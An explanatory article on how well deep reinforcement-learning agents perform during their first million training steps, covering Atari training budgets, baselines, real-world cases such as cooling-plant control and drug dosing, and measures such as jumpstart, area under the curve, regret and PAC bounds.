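# How quickly deep reinforcement-learning agents become competent: performance in the first million steps and why it matters for real-world tasks

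## What is early-training performance, and how does it differ from final performance?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, uses that number to adjust a neural network, and acts again, often tens of millions of times. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) lists real-time strategy games, steering stratospheric balloons, and playing table tennis against elite players among the things such agents now do well.

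Those achievements come at the end of training. At the start, and often for a long time afterwards, an agent plays about as well as someone pressing buttons at random. Early-training performance is how well the agent does over roughly its first million decisions. Final, or asymptotic, performance is the level where improvement flattens out after long training. A method can do well on one and poorly on the other, and a single published score usually measures only one of them.

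### An agent learning Breakout

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each broken brick earns points, and each missed ball costs a life. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, used the game to introduce the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind agent that learned dozens of Atari games with one set of settings. DQN had only the pixels, the controls and the score to learn from. Kumaran and Hassabis pointed out that a person already knows how a ball bounces off a wall before playing Breakout.

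The state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. In Breakout, it is the last four screen images stacked together, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. An action is one of the moves the controls allow, such as left, right or doing nothing. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, which in Breakout is the points gained and is usually zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In Breakout, "keep the paddle under the ball" would be a decent one.

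The return is the sum of the rewards that follow from a given moment, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a brick that breaks a hundred decisions from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one that breaks immediately. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Researchers grade it on the game's undiscounted score, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum.

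### Q-learning in outline

DQN and many of its descendants learn values first and get their policy from those. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible from then on. With correct Q-values the policy is trivial: take the action with the largest one. Q-learning finds them by starting from guesses and repeatedly moving each guess towards a target, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

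y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it landed in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the ball is falling to the left, the agent moves the paddle left, and no brick breaks, so the reward is 0. If the network's current estimate for the best action in the new state is 0.8, the target for "move left" is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. If its estimate for "move left" was 0.5, an update adjusts the weights to raise that estimate slightly. When the game ends there is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

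In a small problem, a table can hold a value for every combination of state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that these values converge to the correct ones as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Breakout has too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the values, and the proof no longer applies.

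DQN used several techniques to keep the network version working. One is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the network trains on random samples, so that each update draws on varied play and the agent can learn from the same moment more than once. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely without it. Another technique is a target network, a copy of the Q-network that stays frozen for a fixed number of updates and supplies the Q-values on the right-hand side of the target. Without the copy, the target would shift every time the network's weights changed. The agent usually takes the highest-valued action, but with some small probability it takes a random one so that it can discover better actions.

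The replay ratio, the number of network updates per decision, is a separate choice that determines how heavily the network trains on its stored experience. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) gives DQN's replay ratio as 0.25, or one update for every four decisions. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 agent designed to learn quickly, performs best with a replay ratio of 8.

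### Why the agent starts badly

A new network has random weights, so its Q-values are arbitrary and the action with the highest value is no better than any other. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores for Breakout as 1.7 points a game for random play and 30.5 for a professional human player.

An agent needs rewards to improve on random play, and they are rare. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, random play averages 0.0 points, so an agent that explores at random may go a long time with nothing to learn from. Rewards are even harder to reach in some other games. Lintunen and Machado count about 70 individual decisions to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, and about 600, in the correct order, to pick up the gun in Private Eye.

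Even after an agent receives a reward, it learns from it slowly. The target for each decision uses the network's estimate for the next one, so the value of breaking a brick spreads backwards roughly one decision at a time, from the impact to the paddle stroke that caused it. With a frozen target network, each of these steps has to wait until the frozen copy is updated. Many later agents add up the real rewards over several decisions before using an estimate, which reduces the number of steps but makes the targets noisier.

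Errors spread in the same way. If the network overrates one state, it also overrates the states that lead there, and because one set of weights produces all the values, correcting the value of one screen shifts the values of others. The maximum in the target adds further bias, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. François-Lavet and colleagues write that learning may be slow or even unstable as a result. In 2019, when Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues tried to speed up learning in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, some of the best algorithms still needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps to learn games that people pick up in minutes.

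### The learning curve

A learning curve plots the agent's performance, usually its average score over recent games, against the amount of experience it has had. The textbook curve starts near random play, rises, and then plateaus. Early-training performance is the left end of the curve, and asymptotic performance is the height of the plateau.

Real learning curves don't always level off. Machado and colleagues published scores at several points in training for a learner that used hand-designed image features instead of a deep network. In Freeway, it scored 28.7 after 10 million frames (individual screen images), 31.8 after 50 million and 31.8 after 200 million, so it had plateaued. In Asterix, its score rose from 2,088 to 3,411 to 4,395 at the same points and was still climbing when training stopped. The asymptotic performance a paper reports is therefore often just the score when the training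 budget ran out. Scores can also fall during training. In Centipede, the same learner reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN peaked much lower but stayed closer to its peak.

### Steps, frames and the usual budgets

An environment step is one decision by the agent and the environment's response. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, but the agent usually picks an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action for all four. Researchers call this frame skipping or action repeat. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark that uses the Sonic games, puts one such step at about a fifteenth of a second. At that rate, a million steps is four million frames, or about eighteen and a half hours of play.

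The shortest common training budget comes from Kaiser and colleagues, who gave their agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, a little under two hours of play per game. This test became known as Atari 100k. The longest is the 200-million-frame protocol, which spread as researchers sought comparisons with DQN and amounts to 50 million steps, or more than 38 days of continuous play. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) gives the ratio between the two as 500 to one. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Atari results at an intermediate budget of 2.5 million steps.

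| Atari budget | Steps (decisions) | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours |
| First million steps | 1 million | 4 million | 18.5 hours |
| Intermediate budget | 2.5 million | 10 million | 1.9 days |
| Long protocol | 50 million | 200 million | 38.6 days |

Outside games, the usual test is the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which the agent must make simulated bodies balance, swing or walk. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) uses the customary budgets of 500,000 steps when the agent receives readings from the body's sensors and one million when it sees only images.

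Which scores count as "final" depends on the training budget. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a Q-learning method for several kinds of task, labels its Atari 100k scores "final performance", which is correct for a benchmark that ends after 100,000 steps. In a 200-million-frame run, that point comes only 0.2 percent of the way through training. Lintunen and Machado train for 200 million frames and average the scores over the last tenth of training, which is five million steps at the usual four frames each. The first million steps are 2 percent of the run and don't directly affect the result. Two agents that play equally well at the end therefore get the same score, even if one was competent after an hour and the other played badly for a day.

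Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that testing agents only after training hides differences in sample efficiency, meaning how few steps an agent needs to reach a given level. They proposed reporting scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. The earliest of these still falls after the first million steps.

Papers also use "steps" to mean either game frames or agent decisions, so a reader who compares two of them can be wrong by a factor of four. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes 200 million environment steps that supply the agent with 50 million inputs, so its steps are frames. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) gives the Atari 100k allowance as 400 thousand actions, four times the number of decisions the agent makes. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) correctly equates 400,000 frames with 100,000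 interactions, but the same appendix reports how long its agent takes to reach "400k environment steps". A million steps is about four hours and forty minutes of Atari if the steps are frames, and eighteen and a half hours if they are decisions. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), a much-cited result on the first million steps, probably means a million frames, because its full budget of 200 million "steps" matches the standard number of frames.

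Simulated control has the same problem with a different multiplier. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, train for 500,000 steps, which they equate with a million frames because each action is applied twice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on the widely used agent DreamerV3, includes repeated actions in its step count. At an action repeat of two, its million-step budget for control from images therefore provides the same amount of experience as Liu and colleagues' 500,000 steps.

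### Four things called a baseline

A score means little without something to set it against, and researchers use the word "baseline" for four different comparisons. Random play and a reference human usually appear together, as the two ends of a scale. The human-normalised score is

(agent − random) / (human − random)

so that random play comes out at 0 and the reference human at 1. In Breakout, the *NASDAQ* agent scores 17 after 100,000 steps, which gives (17 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 0.53. The scale stretches very differently from game to game. The human reference in Private Eye is 69,571, and an agent that collects 100 points there has a normalised score of about 0.001. In Krull the human score is less than twice the random one, so a modest improvement in play can produce a huge normalised score. Feigenbaum and colleagues name Krull, Boxing and Breakout as games that inflate a simple average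 for this sort of reason, and they report the interquartile mean instead, the average of the middle half of scores across games and runs.

The human reference score also varies between studies. Kumaran and Hassabis used a professional games tester, while other work uses the best human score on record. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) calls an agent "superhuman" only if it beats that record. A score above 1 on the usual scale means only that the agent has outscored the reference player.

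More often, "baseline" means another algorithm. Feigenbaum and colleagues compare their agent, MeanQ-BBF, with BBF on Atari 100k and find an interquartile mean of 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF and 0.84 for BBF. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that BBF reached roughly the same level after two hours of play as DQN did after 256 hours. Researchers use such comparisons to track progress in the field, but they do not show whether either agent is good enough to use, because an agent can score several times higher than its rival in a hard game and still be close to random play.

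The fourth baseline is the incumbent policy, the human or machine controller that already runs a real system before the learning agent is introduced. It might be the fixed heating schedule in an office block or an experienced operator at a chemical plant. Atari games have no incumbent, so random play is a natural zero, and poor early play does no harm. In the office block, zero is the performance of the existing heating schedule, which is usually far better than random control. An agent whose learning curve would look impressive in a benchmark paper can perform worse than that schedule for its entire first million steps.

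## Why does poor early performance matter when an agent learns on a real system?

Poor early play in an Atari game wastes only computing time, and an emulator can run many copies of the game at once, faster than real time. An agent learning to control the cooling in an office block has one plant to learn on, which runs only in real time, and its bad decisions waste electricity or leave the tenants too hot.

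Some systems have no accurate simulator, so an agent must learn on the real system, where every exploratory action has real consequences. Such systems also produce data slowly, which leaves the agent few steps to learn from, and their owners will take a controller out of service if it performs below some minimum. If all of this is true of a system, the agent has to perform acceptably from its first action. Its asymptotic performance hardly matters if it performs poorly at first, because the owner will switch it off long before it gets there.

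*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) makes most of this argument in a list of nine obstacles that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) turns the list into simulated test tasks and moves learning on a live system from limited samples to the top.

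### Systems without an accurate simulator

The 2019 paper gives two reasons why a simulator may not be available. Some systems, such as a data centre's cooling plant or a robot handling soft objects, are too complex to model well. Others vary too much. For example, a robot arm that assembles whatever objects arrive would need a new model for each one.

A simulator can also cost too much to be worth building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, an agent that DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane ran on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Engineers can use physics to model a building's heat, but Luo and colleagues thought the effort hard to justify for an older building without an existing model. They had no accurate simulator for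 either plant.

A simulator is more likely to be worth building for an owner with many similar buildings. Meta's data centres share one cooling design, and *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta trains an agent in a physics simulator to control the air supply. Meta chose simulation because an agent learning live could overheat the servers. In a pilot that began in 2021, the agent cut fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average while temperatures stayed within limits. By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing sites. Cooling can be simulated when an owner finds a simulator worth building, although it is often given as an example of a system that cannot be.

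Some drug dosing can also be simulated. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, applied Q-learning to a mathematical model of how the drug givinostat changes blood counts in patients who make too many blood cells. The agent could try bad doses on the model instead of on people. Researchers also train some walking and flying robots in simulation before running the physical robots.

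The most famous successes of deep reinforcement learning are weaker evidence about real systems than they seem. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller. The game was both the simulator and the place of deployment, so the agent never had to handle the differences between a simulator and a real car.

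### Learning and working at the same time

In a benchmark, researchers can let an agent explore freely during training and then switch exploration off for the test. A real system has no separate test, so the agent's exploratory actions affect the service its owner receives. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore measured how much reward an agent loses before it settles at its final level, as well as how high that level is.

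Mistakes on a real system can have lasting effects. A game restarts after a failure, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot's failure may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere its original plan cannot continue. Each attempt also takes up equipment and often a human supervisor. Gazi and colleagues add that an agent that interacts with people can harm them, burden them or drive them away. If someone deletes an app because its messages are badly timed, the agent learns nothing more from that person.

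Developers can limit the damage by filtering out actions that look unsafe. Every five minutes BCOOLER generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, all within 59 fixed limits on what the equipment may do. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and whether it would breach any of 24 limits on temperatures and other readings. The agent discarded combinations it expected to breach a limit, allowing a margin for its own uncertainty, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the agent handed control back to the existing rules when no available action was safe. With such a filter, poor early performance should mostly mean a higher electricity bill. The filter can fail if the predictions are wrong, though, and the 2019 paper warns developers against relying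 on a backup controller.

Another way to avoid harmful exploration is to train the agent on existing records before it acts. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They trained the policy only on logs from the existing controllers, without a simulator or live exploration. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, it improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent and broke no safety limit.

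Logs are less useful for training than that result suggests. The rule-based controller at Luo and colleagues' sites always did the same thing in the same situation, and many of its settings never changed throughout the record. Networks trained on that record therefore learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, and often ignored the agent's actions. Their predictions fitted the records well but were little help in choosing what to do. Luo and colleagues ended up favouring the data that BCOOLER generated itself. Zhan and colleagues coped with narrow logs by building physical knowledge into the model, such as which sensors sit near which cooling units. On a small test rig, their method was the most efficient and never exceeded the temperature limit, while two rival learning methods kept energy use low but let the air get too warm.

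Offline training therefore avoids exploration on the real system, but a policy trained on logged data or in a simulator must still work on its first live step. Freezing it afterwards is safe only if the system stays the same, which is true of Gran Turismo but not of a cooling plant.

### How long a million steps takes

On a real system, the interval between decisions converts a step budget into calendar time.

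| Interval between decisions | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Five minutes | 11 months | 9.5 years |
| One hour | 11 years | 114 years |
| Twelve hours | 137 years | 1,369 years |

BCOOLER worked at five-minute intervals, so it collected about 300 samples a day. At that rate, even the 100,000 steps of Atari 100k would have taken most of a year. The building's manager expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks. Three weeks provides about 6,000 samples, or 0.6 percent of a million steps.

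Waiting would only partly solve the problem. Over nine years, dirt builds up in the heat exchangers and staff clean it out, and sensors drift and technicians recalibrate them. By then, much of the early data no longer describes how the plant behaves. The 2019 paper mentions even slower systems, whose steps last from an hour to several months.

Many copies of a system can share what they learn. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, tested an app that decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt about toothbrushing. Each person took part for 70 days, or only 140 decisions. The algorithm pooled the data of all 79 participants and updated one shared policy every Sunday. This still produced only about 11,000 decisions, and because of the pooling, people who respond differently to prompts got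 the same policy. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) reports that deployed mobile-health algorithms now usually update in batches. It adds that pooling makes one patient's later treatment depend on everyone else's earlier data, which makes it harder to estimate how good the policy is.

Robots benefit more from training in large numbers because each one acts quickly. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) reports on 96 real robots that learn from one another's successes. At ten decisions a second, a fleet of that size would gather a million steps in about 17 minutes. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed in 2020 that training on many copies needs as much data in total as training on one, so a fleet may finish sooner yet make just as many mistakes, such as dropping objects.

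Having few steps available is also a reason to use a simpler model than a deep network. The toothbrushing app used linear regression, starting from an estimate the researchers had set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data-centre controller that started with little or no prior knowledge, learned a linear model of the cooling system by exploring randomly within safe bounds, and then used the model to plan. Where a linear model is good enough, the agent may never need a million steps. It needs that many when the system is too complicated for a linear model, which is also when the gap between the steps required and the steps available is widest.

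### What owners will accept

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester write that owners often decide whether to grant access to a system based on how well the initial policy performs, because it usually has to meet a minimum standard. They cite no cases, but later projects fit the claim. The operator of the Chinese data centre first let Zhan and colleagues control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and all of them only after the earlier stages had worked. *LC-Opt* (2025) plans an even slower path for the liquid cooling of supercomputers. The agent would learn in a simulator, be shown to work on a small physical rig, and then run in "shadow mode", where software logs its decisions beside those of the existing controller without carrying them out. It would then take control in phases.

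In these examples, owners grant access in stages. There is less evidence that owners withdraw access, and that part of the argument rests mostly on common sense and on deadlines like the one BCOOLER faced. BCOOLER met the standard, saving 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other over three months of alternating days with the existing controller. Engineers had already tuned that controller, so it was harder to beat than the average plant's.

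An owner with no fixed threshold still has to recover early losses. Suppose an agent uses 20 percent more energy than the incumbent policy while it learns and 10 percent less afterwards. Each day of learning then takes two days of savings to offset. If learning takes 10,000 steps at five-minute intervals, the owner breaks even about three and a half months after the agent starts. If it takes a million steps, breaking even takes more than 28 years, probably longer than the equipment will last. When the learning period is short and the service life is long, the final level of performance decides the outcome. Early performance matters whatever the final level when learning takes up much of the system's working life, or when a single failure costs more than years of savings.

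The threshold also makes an agent's starting point more important than its speed of learning, since even a fast learner begins below the incumbent if it starts from random control. To meet the threshold, an agent needs a high jumpstart, which is the gain in initial performance from prior data or training.

### Which tasks fit the argument

A cooling plant in a one-off building is the best example of a system where poor early performance matters. It has no ready simulator, produces about 300 samples a day, and serves people who notice when it fails. Zhan and colleagues call it nearly impossible to let an agent learn by interacting with a live data centre. BCOOLER did learn that way, retraining every day, but it ran in ordinary buildings, with a safety filter and an existing controller as safeguards. In 2026, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* still lists sample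 efficiency and safe exploration among the obstacles, and describes them as most acute at supercomputing sites.

In drug dosing, an agent's early mistakes could harm patients, so researchers tend to train agents without letting them treat anyone. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained an insulin policy on the records of 5,228 patients. On held-out patients, its estimated reward was 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. That estimate comes from records of doses other people prescribed, so the policy would get its first direct test only when it dosed real patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* calls for prospective trials before anyone deploys such a policy.

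Digital health programmes with lower stakes let an algorithm learn on participants. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) presents a trial in which an algorithm adjusts app notifications about salt for people with high blood pressure while the trial runs. Nobody has an accurate simulator of how people react to such messages, and each participant supplies few decisions, but a badly timed notification does little harm by itself. When the toothbrushing app's software failed to build a schedule, the backup was to send each prompt with a probability of one half, whereas controlling a chiller at random like this would be reckless.

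Poor early performance is only partly a problem for recommender systems. A service with a billion daily users makes a million decisions in under 90 seconds, so it can collect data quickly, and the company has huge logs to start from. But users cannot be simulated well, their reactions may take weeks to show, and they can leave after a run of poor suggestions. The operator can limit the loss by trying a new policy on a small share of users, which the owner of a single chiller plant cannot do.

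For a robot doing contact-rich work, such as pushing a plug into a socket or folding cloth, 28 hours of continuous practice is practical. Poor early performance is still expensive because failures break parts and a person has to put everything back after each failed attempt.

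## How is the speed of early learning measured?

The usual measures of learning speed can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose the owner of a cooling plant is choosing between two learning agents and starts by comparing their learning curves, which show average reward per step. The existing controller scores 70, and the highest possible score is 100. Agent A has already trained on the existing controller's logs. It scores 60 on its first live step, improves at a steady rate to 80 at one million steps, and stays there. Agent B starts from random weights. It scores 0 at first, improves at a steady rate to 100 at two million steps, and stays there.

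Most of those measures come from research on transfer learning, where an agent uses what it learned on one task to get better at another. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five of them and concludes that no single one is sufficient.

### Measures that read one point on the curve

The jumpstart is the difference between the two agents' scores before either has learned anything on the new task. If R(t) is an agent's score at step t, then

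jumpstart = R_A(0) − R_B(0) = 60 − 0 = 60

A single score is noisy, so *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (Foglino, Christakou and Leonetti, 2019) averages the returns of an agent's first few episodes. Over the first 100,000 steps, agent A averages 61 and agent B averages 2.5. Taylor and Stone object that the jumpstart leaves out learning altogether. For example, an agent that stayed at 60 forever would have the same jumpstart as A.

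Time to threshold is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a chosen score δ:

T(δ) = the smallest t for which R(t) ≥ δ

| Threshold | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at once | 1.0 million steps |
| 70 | 0.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 80 | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 90 | never | 1.8 million |

A reaches a threshold of 70 almost three times as fast as B, but only B reaches 90. The choice of threshold therefore decides which one counts as faster, and Taylor and Stone call that choice potentially arbitrary. Reporting several thresholds helps, but readers then have to compare a table instead of a single number.

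Some papers set the threshold from their own results. *ARROW* (2026), which presents a world-model agent, uses 85 percent of the highest median score that any of the compared methods reached. For A and B, that threshold is 85, which B reaches after 1.7 million steps and A never reaches. If B were replaced by a method that levelled off at 80, the threshold would drop to 68 and A would pass it after 400,000 steps, even though its learning had not changed. For the plant's owner, the existing controller's score of 70 is a much less arbitrary threshold.

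Asymptotic performance is 80 for A and 100 for B. Taylor and Stone point out that it is hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving, and that waiting to find out may take too long. If training ended at one million steps, the "final" scores would be 80 for A and 50 for B, which would wrongly rank A above B. Because a neural network's performance can also fall during training, Foglino and colleagues use the best score from any test in the run, which they call the max-return.

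### Measures that add up the curve

The area under the curve counts all the reward an agent collects while it learns. Researchers have scores only at certain steps t₁, t₂ and so on, so they join the points with straight lines and add up the strips underneath:

AUC = Σ ½ · (R(tᵢ) + R(tᵢ₊₁)) · (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

*AltNet* (2025), a paper on keeping networks able to learn, divides this area by the million training steps to get an average score. Over the first million steps, the average is 70 for A and 25 for B.

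Papers that report a "normalised" area calculate it in different ways. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes the plain average of evenly spaced test scores. With tests every 250,000 steps and none at step zero, A would get 72.5 and B 31.25, slightly above their true averages because the lowest score, at step zero, is left out. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales each score so that random play is 0 and the best score of any compared algorithm is 1, and counts anything worse than random as 0. If random play scores 0, A gets 70/80, or 0.88, over the first million steps, and B gets 0.31. Adding a third algorithm that reached the maximum of 100 in that time would lower these figures to 0.70 and 0.25. The order of A and B on one task would stay the same, but rescaling changes how much each task counts in an average over many tasks, so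 adding an algorithm can change the order of the others.

Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio compares the two areas directly. (Later work calls it the total-reward ratio.)

r = (area with prior training − area without) / area without

| Steps counted | Average score, A | Average score, B | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 70 | 25 | 1.80 |
| 2 million | 75 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 million | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0 |
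| 10 million | 79 | 90 | −0.12 |

B's policy becomes better than A's at 1.6 million steps, but B's total reward does not catch up with A's until 4.5 million. At one decision every five minutes, as in the cooling plants that BCOOLER controlled, 4.5 million steps take about 43 years. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a little over five days. The owner of the plant should choose A, while the owner of the robot may well prefer B, if B does not break the robot on the first day.

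Taylor and Stone recommend total reward for tasks of a definite length, since otherwise the result depends on when counting stops. They also warn that adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio, although multiplying every reward by a constant does not. If both agents scored 100 points more at every step, the ratio for the first million steps would fall from 1.8 to 0.36, even though neither agent behaved differently.

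### Does prior data count as a cost?

Agent A's head start came from logs, and none of the figures so far include the steps it took to record them. Taylor and Stone distinguish between ignoring earlier training and adding it to the total. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) calls the first weak transfer and the second strong transfer. To measure strong transfer, a researcher can shift the agent's learning curve to the right by the number of steps already used.

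Shifting A's curve by 900,000 steps to count its logged data would bring it to 70 at 1.4 million steps, the same as B. With a longer log, B reaches 70 first. A plant that logs a reading every five minutes produces only about 105,000 steps a year, so with one year of logs A would still reach 70 well before B.

Whether to count data gathered before the agent starts its real task depends on why the data exist. Logs from a plant's old controller cost the owner nothing extra, because the controller had to run the plant anyway. Demonstrations recorded specially for the agent take extra work, and a simulator uses computing time but breaks no equipment. In 2009, Taylor and Stone found that most existing methods ignored the time spent on earlier tasks. Foglino and colleagues include it in their time to threshold, which adds up the agent's actions in every training task. For a robot that practises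 in simulation before doing a delicate real job, they instead use the jumpstart and the reward lost on the real job, because poor actions do damage there.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote their 2019 pair of measures for an agent that replaces an existing controller. The first is the return of the policy that comes from training on that controller's data:

J_start = R(Train(D_B))

Here D_B is the old controller's log, Train is the learning method, and R is the return of the resulting policy. J_start for agent A is 60. Unlike the jumpstart, J_start is an absolute score, so the owner can compare it with the minimum the plant requires. The paper suggests measuring it with logs of different sizes and from controllers of different quality, to see whether a method still works when the log is short or the controller was poor.

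An owner would want to know J_start before the policy runs on the plant. J_start can be estimated from logs alone, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from the old one.

The second measure is the least data with which the method exceeds a required return R_min:

J_eff = the smallest |D| for which R(Train(D)) > R_min

This is time to threshold, measured in data instead of time. With R_min at 70, A needs just over 500,000 steps of its own, plus the logs if D includes them. The formula doesn't specify whether it does, so a paper that reports J_eff should state which steps it counted.

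### Regret

Regret is the theorists' version of the area under the curve. It adds up how far the agent fell short of the best possible policy:

Regret(K) = Σ (ρ* − ρ_k), over episodes k = 1 to K

In this formula, ρ* is the expected return of the best policy and ρ_k is the expected return of the policy the agent used in episode k. Over a fixed stretch of training, regret is the best possible total minus the actual total, so it ranks agents the same way as the area under the curve. In the example, A falls short of the best policy by an average of 30 points a step over the first million steps, and B by 75. B's regret stops growing at two million steps, but A's keeps growing by 20 points a step and overtakes B's at 4.5 million.

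Outside such examples, researchers usually don't know the best possible return, which is one reason why, as Gazi and colleagues point out, algorithms are hard to benchmark by regret. Researchers use a known value instead. Foglino and colleagues choose a level g and calculate N·g minus the total return of the N episodes. With g set to the existing controller's 70, A performs worse than the controller for 500,000 steps and has made up the lost return by one million. B makes up its lost return at 3.3 million. For an owner, this is probably the most useful form of regret, because it measures the return lost by replacing a controller that already works.

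Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020) measure regret against the best final score among the algorithms under test. They add up an agent's shortfall until its returns settle near that score, then divide by the score to express the loss in episodes' worth of reward. They trained two strong control algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on four simulated tasks, and DMPO had higher regret on every one. The measure is designed so that adding an algorithm with a higher final score would raise the regret of both.

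Theorists prove upper limits on regret for problems small enough to fit in a table, so these results do not cover a deep network playing Breakout. One algorithm with such a proof is UCB-VI, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action it has rarely tried, and so explores it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give its regret after K episodes, apart from constants and logarithms, as at most

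√(S·M·H³·K) + S²·M·H³

for a problem with S states, M actions and H steps in an episode, where each step pays between 0 and 1. The first term is close to the best that any algorithm can achieve. The second does not depend on K, and it dominates early on.

In a toy problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps an episode, the second term is 1.6 million, while an agent that earned nothing could lose only 10 points an episode. The bound is therefore no better than assuming total failure until about 170,000 episodes, or 1.7 million steps, have passed. Without the second term, it would become informative after 800 episodes. With it, the bound is uninformative throughout the first million steps, even in a problem this small. Chen and colleagues call this early stretch the burn-in, and much recent theory aims to shorten or remove it.

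### PAC and Uniform-PAC

A regret bound limits only the total reward lost during learning, so it doesn't distinguish a few large mistakes from many small ones. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) give the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications and frequent mild side effects could add up to the same regret. They also show that an algorithm with the best possible regret bound may keep making mistakes forever, though less and less often.

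PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", limits the number of bad episodes instead. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best return by more than ε. An algorithm is PAC for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ if

P(N_ε > F) ≤ δ

where the cap F grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Sample complexity, the closely related quantity that Chen and colleagues use, is the number of samples an algorithm needs before it can, with high probability, produce one policy within ε of the best.

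Experimenters can roughly observe this by measuring time to threshold. If the best score is 100 and the tolerance is 30, steps that score below 70 are bad, and A has 500,000 of them while B has 1.4 million. At a tolerance of 20, A has no bad steps after the first million, so it could stay at 80 forever and still satisfy a PAC guarantee. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms stay at a fixed level like this because they stop learning once their policy is good enough.

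A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is weak for the early phase of learning. It limits the number of bad episodes, but the agent may perform as badly as possible in each one, and they need not all come at the start.

Uniform-PAC requires the cap to hold at every tolerance at once:

P(N_ε > F(1/ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ

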